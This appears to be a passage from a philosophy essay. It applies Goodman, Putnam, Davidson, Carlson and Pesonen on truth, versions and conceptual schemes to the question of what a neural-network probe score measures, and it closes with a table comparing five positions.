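Putnam concludes that one world allows several true descriptions. Goodman (1984), in *Notes on the Well-Made World*, draws a more radical conclusion from statements about the earth. He considers it true that the earth stands still and also true that it revolves around the sun, although nothing moves while it is at rest. He calls the systems to which such statements belong "versions", and he rejects three ways of reconciling them:

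1. We could tie each statement to its own system, so that the earth rests in one and moves in the other. But this tells us only about the systems, and there are also systems on which the earth is flat. If we add that both systems are true, the contradiction returns.
2. We could say that the earth moves relative to the sun and is at rest relative to Mount Everest. Goodman takes the first statement to mean "if the sun is at rest, then the earth moves", and each half of that sentence again needs something to be relative to.
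3. We could describe only the changing distances between bodies, and treat speed and direction as products of our point of view. But distance also depends on the frame of reference.

Goodman infers that no feature of the world is independent of every version. If we remove every feature that comes from some version, "'the world' rapidly evaporates", and nothing is left to compare the versions with. He therefore assigns conflicting true versions to different actual worlds or, when that becomes awkward, talks only about versions.

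His reason for rejecting the second solution is unconvincing. "The earth moves relative to the sun" can mean that the line from the sun to the earth keeps changing direction against the distant stars. "The earth is at rest relative to Mount Everest" can mean that the mountain stays at the same distances from other places on the ground. Read this way, both statements are complete and true of the same world.

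The space-time interval is a better candidate for the third solution than distance, because it is the same for all observers. Goodman would answer that objects, space and time also depend on versions, but the example of motion does not establish this. He needs cases like Putnam's two accounts of points, and Putnam replies that those accounts do not conflict. Putnam adds that although nobody can describe reality without a description, it doesn't follow that only descriptions exist.

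Declos (2019), in *Goodman's Many Worlds*, discusses the objection that there cannot be many actual worlds because a world is supposed to include everything. Declos suggests that Goodman uses "world" more as historians do when they speak of the medieval world, to pick out a range of things. Declos also reports Israel Scheffler's complaint that Goodman sometimes uses the word for versions and sometimes for the things they describe. If an engineer's floor plan and list of rooms are two "worlds" only in the sense that they are two versions, the claim is uncontroversial. It is harder to accept if they describe two different realities, because then one vacuum cleaner is in both just because someone drew a plan and wrote a list.

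Goodman counted paintings and music, as well as scientific theories, as versions of the world. In a 1978 review of his work in The New York Review of Books, W. V. Quine said he would count only physical theories, though he granted that there might be rival physical theories with no way to decide between them. Quine's reason, which Kammer (2020) discusses, was that physics has to account for every change in the world's microscopic states, and nobody expects this of other versions.

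### The world before anyone described it

Scheffler asked whether Goodman's view implies that people made the stars. Goodman answered that although nobody built the Big Dipper, people made it a constellation by picking out a group of stars and naming the group after its shape. People also decided which clouds of glowing gas to call stars, so he thought people made them stars in a similar sense.

Putnam replies that "Big Dipper" and "star" work differently. People learn which stars belong to the Big Dipper when they learn the name, so convention settles its membership, but no such list settles what counts as a star. People created the concept of a star, with its partly arbitrary boundaries, but they did not make it apply to Sirius. If astronomers discovered that all the lights in the Big Dipper were giant lamps, it would still be the Big Dipper, but the lamps would not be stars. Similarly,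 evaluators can define "fresh crater", but they then have to find out which craters fit the definition.

McGinn raises a simpler objection in *Against World-Making*. The universe existed before anyone described it, and its history produced the people who now describe it, so they cannot have made it. McGinn grants that we make constellations, money and systems of measurement, but argues that we do not make the natural world to which we apply them.

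Goodman replied to this objection that a version makes the stars, but makes them as things that existed long before the version did. This lets him say that the stars are old, but he still has to explain why a version that made them younger than humanity would be wrong. The natural answer is that the stars really are older, but Goodman cannot give it because it appeals to a fact that holds apart from all versions.

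He looked instead for features of the versions themselves, and once suggested treating truth as acceptability that is never lost. He later dropped the suggestion, according to Künne (1993) in *Truth, rightness, and permanent acceptability*. Künne argues that permanent acceptability is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. The reported Mars crater that turned out not to exist shows why it might not be sufficient. Without the sharper images, people might have accepted the label permanently, even though there was no crater.

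### Davidson on scheme and content

Goodman denied that any raw material lies beneath our versions of the world. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that without such material, it also makes no sense to speak of different conceptual schemes. He argues against dividing a scheme, which supplies concepts, from a content, which has no description of its own.

If that picture were right, two schemes could differ so much that nobody could translate between the languages that express them. Davidson asks what would make something a language if nobody could translate it. One answer is that it organises the world, but people can only organise what already has parts. You can organise a closet by rearranging the shoes and shirts, but you would be baffled if someone told you to organise the closet itself and not the things in it. A language that organises the world must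 therefore pick out many of the things ours does, so we could translate much of it.

Another answer is that a language fits all possible experience. Davidson replies that a theory which fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory. A foreign scheme would then be a set of sentences that are largely true but impossible to translate. He doubts that we understand this idea, because our best account of truth, by the logician Alfred Tarski, relies on translation. For Spanish, for example, the account has to imply that

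"La nieve es blanca" is true if and only if snow is white,

and the second half of this sentence translates the first.

Davidson does accept small failures of translation. One language may have a simple word for a class of things that another language has no words to pick out. We can recognise such a gap because we can translate most of what surrounds it. He also argues that we can't always tell a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs. If a friend with good eyesight watches a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl, the friend may be mistaken about the boat or may use the word "yawl" differently. To interpret anyone, we have to start by assuming that most of their beliefs are true.

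Training a probe involves a similar assumption. The procedure selects the readout whose readings agree with the labels most often, and the evaluator counts the disagreements as errors. The friend's case also resembles that of the vacuum cleaner, whose readings might be wrong or might track its distance from the charging station.

Davidson's argument counts against description-free accuracy, which requires activations to fit the living room itself, apart from any description. By his reasoning, saying that something fits the room adds nothing to saying that some statement about the room is true, and a statement needs a vocabulary.

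The same reasoning removes a common argument for relativism. The argument is that a floor plan can only be accurate "for us", because no plan matches the room as it is apart from any description. This depends on treating such a match as real accuracy and the plan's accuracy as second best. If the idea of such a match makes no sense, there is no better kind of accuracy for the plan to lack. Davidson concludes that the truth of a sentence depends on its language, but is otherwise "as objective as can be".

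Davidson's argument has gaps. Goldberg (2012), in *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth*, points out that a scheme may relate to its content in ways other than organising or fitting it. Goldberg also asks why Davidson has not shown that everyone shares a single scheme. Davidson answers that we cannot call schemes the same if we have no idea what it would mean for them to differ. Goldberg replies that we could still identify a shared scheme by contrasting languages with noises that are not language.

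The argument is also about speakers, whose words we interpret together with their beliefs. It does not show that every feature of a neural network has an English name. A network could contain a variable that people have no word for, and researchers could discover it the way Davidson allows, by first understanding most of what surrounds it.

### A model that is wrong without a ground truth

In the Topos Institute's *The Sun is Good* (2025), Kevin Carlson argues that world models have no "ground truth" to be compared with but can still be wrong. Carlson defines a world model as a representation by which someone organises part of the world, with examples ranging from a formula for national income to "God is love". These models have no ground truth, Carlson says, because the world is not an object. This argument draws on Schopenhauer, for whom a chaotic flow of existence lies behind everything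 that appears to us. To someone who believes that vaccines cause autism, however, Carlson would cite observations and argue that the belief is inconsistent with reasonable quantitative models.

Inconsistency between models is not enough to show which models are wrong. If one model puts the vacuum cleaner 140 cm from the wall and another puts it 190 cm away, at least one is wrong, but the conflict counts equally against both. If both put it 190 cm away, they don't conflict, but they may both be wrong. Somebody has to measure the distance to find out. Carlson does mention observations, but an observation can count against a model only if its result depends on something besides people's models.

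Whether Carlson can hold both claims depends on what "ground truth" means. If it means the world apart from any description, the claims are compatible, because a model cannot be compared with such a world but can still be wrong by the standard of its own vocabulary. If it means anything outside a model that can make the model wrong, the claims contradict each other. In the vaccine example, researchers must define autism and choose which children to compare, but their definitions do not determine how many children in each group are autistic. The stronger idea that the world in itself is a chaotic mess is harder to defend, because it describes something that is supposed to lack a description and is open to Davidson's objection to uninterpreted content.

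Carlson mainly wants to help people compare models. In one story, Alice and Bob argue about sunscreen by citing studies and anecdotes, but Bob is also influenced by a half-religious feeling that the sun is good. Carlson recommends that people write down such hidden assumptions, and the institute is building software called CatColab that can express models in several formal languages and describe translations between them. Through translation, Alice and Bob could learn whether they really disagree or are answering different questions, like the people who count three objects and those who count seven, but not how much sunlight causes skin cancer.

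### Five accounts of a probe score

Pesonen (2026), in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, proposes a pragmatist standard that judges representations by whether they are adequate for a purpose, without relying on a match to the world. Scientists draw conclusions about a thing by studying a model that stands in for it. Many good models are literally false, such as the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey, which leave out most of what happens in a real population. For Pesonen, accuracy is only one of the things a model may be good for. Scientists can stipulate what their models are about, but a mind cannot do this for its own representations, so Pesonen relies on learning to select the ones that work.

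None of these philosophers was writing about probes, but their positions suggest different accounts of what a probe score measures.

| Position | Which description to use | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Realism with one privileged description | The one that follows the world's own divisions | Agreement with the structure of the world, but only if the labels follow it |
| Realism without a privileged description | Any description with clear enough conditions for its labels | Agreement with facts that the evaluator selects but does not create |
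| Pluralism | Any right description | Correctness under that description |
| Davidson's view | One that makes the readings intelligible in the evaluator's language | How often the readings are true once translated |
| Pragmatism | One that suits the purpose | How useful the readings are as a stand-in for the state |

The first position promises the most but gives evaluators little they can use. Lewis's most natural properties, for instance, are those of fundamental physics. Nobody can label a photograph of Mars particle by particle, and such labels wouldn't tell a rover's planners which ground to avoid. A realist of this kind would still have to score the network on terrain classes and explain what that score measures.

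Thompson (1991), in *Is Internal Realism a Philosophy of Scheme and Content?*, notes that a realist does not have to believe in exactly one true description, because the world itself may be such that several descriptions are true of it. Thompson objects that we then lose any idea of how the world is apart from our theories. But an evaluator does not need that idea to find out whether a patch of ground is smooth or rough.

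Putnam's pluralism gives almost the same account of a score as realism without a privileged description, because he accepts a reality that people did not make. The two views still disagree about whether it makes sense to speak of all the objects there are, but no probe score depends on that. In Goodman's pluralism, the labels describe a world that exists only through the description, which makes it hard to explain how an expert can apply a well-defined label and still be wrong.

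Davidson's view also does not change ordinary scores. If the label is 140 cm and the reading is 143 cm, the error is 3 cm, and on his view there is no further question about how well the reading matches the room independently of a scale such as centimetres.

Of the five positions, only pragmatism can change how two networks rank on the same labels. Imagine one network that places both the robot and the doorway 50 cm too far east, and another that places the robot correctly but the doorway 20 cm too far east. The first network has the larger error in the robot's position, but the robot still drives the right distance, whereas with the second network it misses the doorway. A pragmatist who wants the robot to reach the hall will prefer the first network. The other four positions also allow this sensible choice, since they can distinguish usefulness from accuracy.

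A pragmatist who wants to replace accuracy with usefulness has a harder task, because somebody still has to establish that the first robot reached the hall and the second did not. If "the robot reached the hall" is simply true, at least one statement is correct for reasons other than its usefulness. If it is only useful to believe, the pragmatist has to explain why, which again requires knowing where the robot is.
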